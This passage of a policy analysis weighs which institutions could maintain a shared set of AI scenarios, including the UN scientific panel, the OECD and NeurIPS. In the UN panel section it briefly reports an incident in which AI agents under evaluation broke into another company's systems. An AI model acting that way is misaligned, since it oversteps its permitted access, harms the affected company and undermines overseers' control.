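Her main argument does apply to a shared set. This kind of analysis benefits the whole community more than any single organisation, so each organisation has too little reason to pay for it. Similarly, an economist who spends a month correcting a shared dataset helps every user but gets no paper from it. A team with its own budget could do this work as its main job.

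Buhl also suggested a trial in which two people would spend a month on one scenario, at a cost of about $16,000 in salaries. A similar trial could test a shared set. Two people could write a single scenario, give it to an economist and an energy modeller, and check whether both understood it the same way.

She was only moderately enthusiastic about her proposal, which she based on about 20 hours of research. The people best able to run the group might have more valuable things to do, and the group could struggle to get time from experts and leaders. She also wanted a team that people working on existential risk would trust and see as fairly neutral. The maintainer of a shared set would need the same trust from labour economists and energy ministries, many of whom have never heard of those organisations.

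A single institute can maintain a simpler set on its own. In Germany, appliedAI Institute's *preparing for the age of ai* is an online outlook with three projections for the next 36 months. Its versions are numbered and its expert reviews are dated. The institute gives accelerated progress a 45 percent probability. One organisation can make updates quickly, but the choice of projections and the probabilities remain its own view.

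### A scientific conference

NeurIPS, the AI research conference, has the technical knowledge a maintainer would need. More than 16,000 people attended in 2024. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* recommends starting with low-cost trials, including a working group that meets throughout the year, a special track for policy research, and a public debate with surveys of researchers before and after the conference.

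A survey could help improve a shared set by asking thousands of researchers which draft scenarios they found implausible and which futures the drafters had missed. The conference is less suited to drafting, because most of its researchers know much more about machine learning than about labour markets or diplomacy. It also depends heavily on AI companies for money, and their employees are prominent among its leaders and attendees. The paper proposes to manage these conflicts of interest much as NeurIPS already manages them in peer review.

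Seeking consensus could weaken a set of scenarios. The paper acknowledges the criticism that the IPCC may play down extreme possibilities because it concentrates on estimates experts can agree on. That would be a drawback in a reference set, so whoever approves the set should ask whether each scenario is worth studying. People can agree on that even when they disagree about how likely the scenario is.

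### Governments and the OECD

The UK's Government Office for Science already convenes experts, drafts scenarios, revises them and helps departments use them. Its partner, the AI Security Institute, tests advanced models, some before release. The office hopes that other governments, industry and civil society will also find the scenarios useful. A government office is more likely than a small charity to still have funding in five years, although a new minister could have other priorities.

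Acceptance abroad would be harder. The office writes mainly about what AI could mean for the UK, and other governments may not want to base their plans on a British view of their policies. The office can also be slow to publish; its first edition was delayed.

A government can share the work with an outside body. In Canada, the think tank CIGI and a government office ran AI scenarios together in 2025. The resulting report, CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), carries a notice that the opinions are the authors' own, so officials can contribute without committing the government to its contents.

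The OECD would be more widely accepted as the maintainer than any single government. It already has capability scales and four trajectories based on them, and it set up an expert group on AI futures in 2023. According to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023), members discussed the group's aims and heard about a possible questionnaire to help set its priorities. A group like this could convene the writers of a shared set or review their drafts. But most OECD members are rich countries, and neither China nor India is a member.

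### The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the widest membership of the candidates. The UN General Assembly adopted the panel's mandate without a vote in the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, so the members come from at least 20 countries.

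The panel's job is to synthesise and analyse existing research and publish one summary report a year, with shorter briefs when necessary. Writing new scenarios would stretch this mandate. The panel could more easily review a set that other people had written, or use it to organise the findings in its annual report. But the resolution limits it to non-military matters, so the panel would have trouble with a scenario that could end in war, such as CFG's "Arms race".

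The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has worked quickly so far. Its members first met in March 2026, and its *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July. In September it released a brief on an incident from that summer, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes the brief as an advance unedited version. Oweke notes that such briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. The panel's speed therefore doesn't show that it could approve a detailed set of scenarios within a few months.

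The panel is also not fully independent. Oweke reports that four of its 40 members work mainly for large US technology companies. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have some influence over the panel's administration and more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The resulting panel is further from governments than *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) recommended. Governments may find it easier to ignore conclusions they had no part in approving.

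The panel also lacks secure funding. The UN has to support it from existing resources, though governments, companies and foundations may make voluntary contributions, which the UN must disclose. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms during its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027. A maintainer needs to plan several versions ahead, but the panel can't yet be sure of its role after its second annual report, due in May 2027.

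The International AI Safety Report also has wide support. Governments commissioned it at the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, and 96 experts contributed to the first edition. They included an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the European Union and the UN. The report's main purpose in that edition was to bring together existing evidence and identify where scientists already agreed.

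*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* argues against giving the report the added job of forming consensus, because it already takes more than a hundred people many months. Writing scenarios would add a similar burden. However, once researchers had used a common set, the report could show which findings depend on which scenario. Yoshua Bengio leads the report, co-chairs the UN panel, and was interviewed as a specialist for the OECD's scenarios. Dividing the work among these three bodies would therefore provide less independent checking than it seems to.

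### A company-funded institute

The Anthropic Institute's economic model shows one advantage of company backing, because it uses data about Claude that outside economists couldn't have collected. Nobody appears to have suggested that the institute maintain a shared set.

An institute funded by one AI company would have limited access to evidence, because OpenAI and Google have little reason to give confidential data to a competitor's institute. Its funding would also depend on the company's finances and priorities. It would be better suited to contributing data and running the common scenarios through its own model, while an independent body decided what went into the set.

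### How the work could be shared

The table gives a rough judgement of each candidate on the six tests.

| Candidate | Independence | Technical knowledge | Unpublished evidence | Acceptance | Speed | Lasting funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal research network | Good | Good | Poor | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Small dedicated team | Good | Good | Poor | Poor | Good | Depends on funder |
| NeurIPS | Poor | Good on AI only | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair |
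| UK Government Office for Science | Good | Good | Fair | Poor | Fair | Good |
| OECD | Good | Fair | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good |
| UN panel | Fair | Good | Poor | Good | Fair | Uncertain |
| International AI Safety Report | Good | Good | Poor | Good | Fair | Uncertain |
| Company-funded institute | Poor | Good | Good for one company | Poor | Good | Depends on company |

No candidate does well on every test, but some weaknesses matter only for certain tasks. A small paid team could draft the scenarios and answer users' questions, because neither task requires 30 governments to endorse the team. A committee with members from many countries could approve each version, and would need to meet only a few times a year. Companies could supply data without having a vote.

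Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend spreading the capacity to check influential forecasts across universities, civil society, governments and international partnerships, so that the work continues and remains independent. Several funders could likewise share the cost of a scenario set, with a limit on each contribution. The maintainer would then have to spend more time raising money, but no funder could close the set down alone.

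The approving committee would be the hardest part to set up, because someone has to appoint it. If the drafters chose its members, they could pick people who agreed with them. An open call for nominations, with the UN panel's limit of two people per country or employer, would make that harder.

### Who would be missing

A set written by a few British and American groups could unintentionally leave out important futures. For example, someone from a Chinese university might have noticed in the first draft that CFG's rules excluded scenarios in which a Chinese company has a year's lead.

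Some common measures also work badly outside rich countries. Where most people have informal jobs and no unemployment insurance, a clerk who loses her job may start selling food in the street the next week. The unemployment rate hardly changes, although her income has fallen. A scenario that measures the harm from AI only by unemployment would leave out this loss of income.

A country can also suffer from AI that its own firms don't use. A city that depends on call centres serving American banks would lose that work if the banks switched to AI, even if no local company had adopted it. The drafters would therefore have to describe adoption in the countries that buy services as well as in those that sell them.

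Six regional workshops to bring in more people would cost about $460,000 if each cost as much as the Boston conference. That is nearly as much as the four staff and two meetings in the earlier estimate. If the workshops added four months to an eight-month development process, the average age of the evidence in a yearly release would rise from 14 months to 18.

The maintainer could avoid most of the delay by holding the workshops while researchers were using the current version and applying the results to the next one. This would suit the narratives, because a perspective missing from them usually matters for years. It would work less well for new evidence about AI's abilities, which might be out of date by the time the drafters used it.

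Workshop participants also have less influence than drafters, who make the main choices before anyone else sees the text. If drafters are unpaid, most will be people whose employers can spare them. Three paid drafters from regions that existing AI scenarios neglect would cost about $275,000 a year at Convergence Analysis's rates. They could start when the rest of the team does, so they wouldn't delay a release, but three people couldn't represent most of the world.
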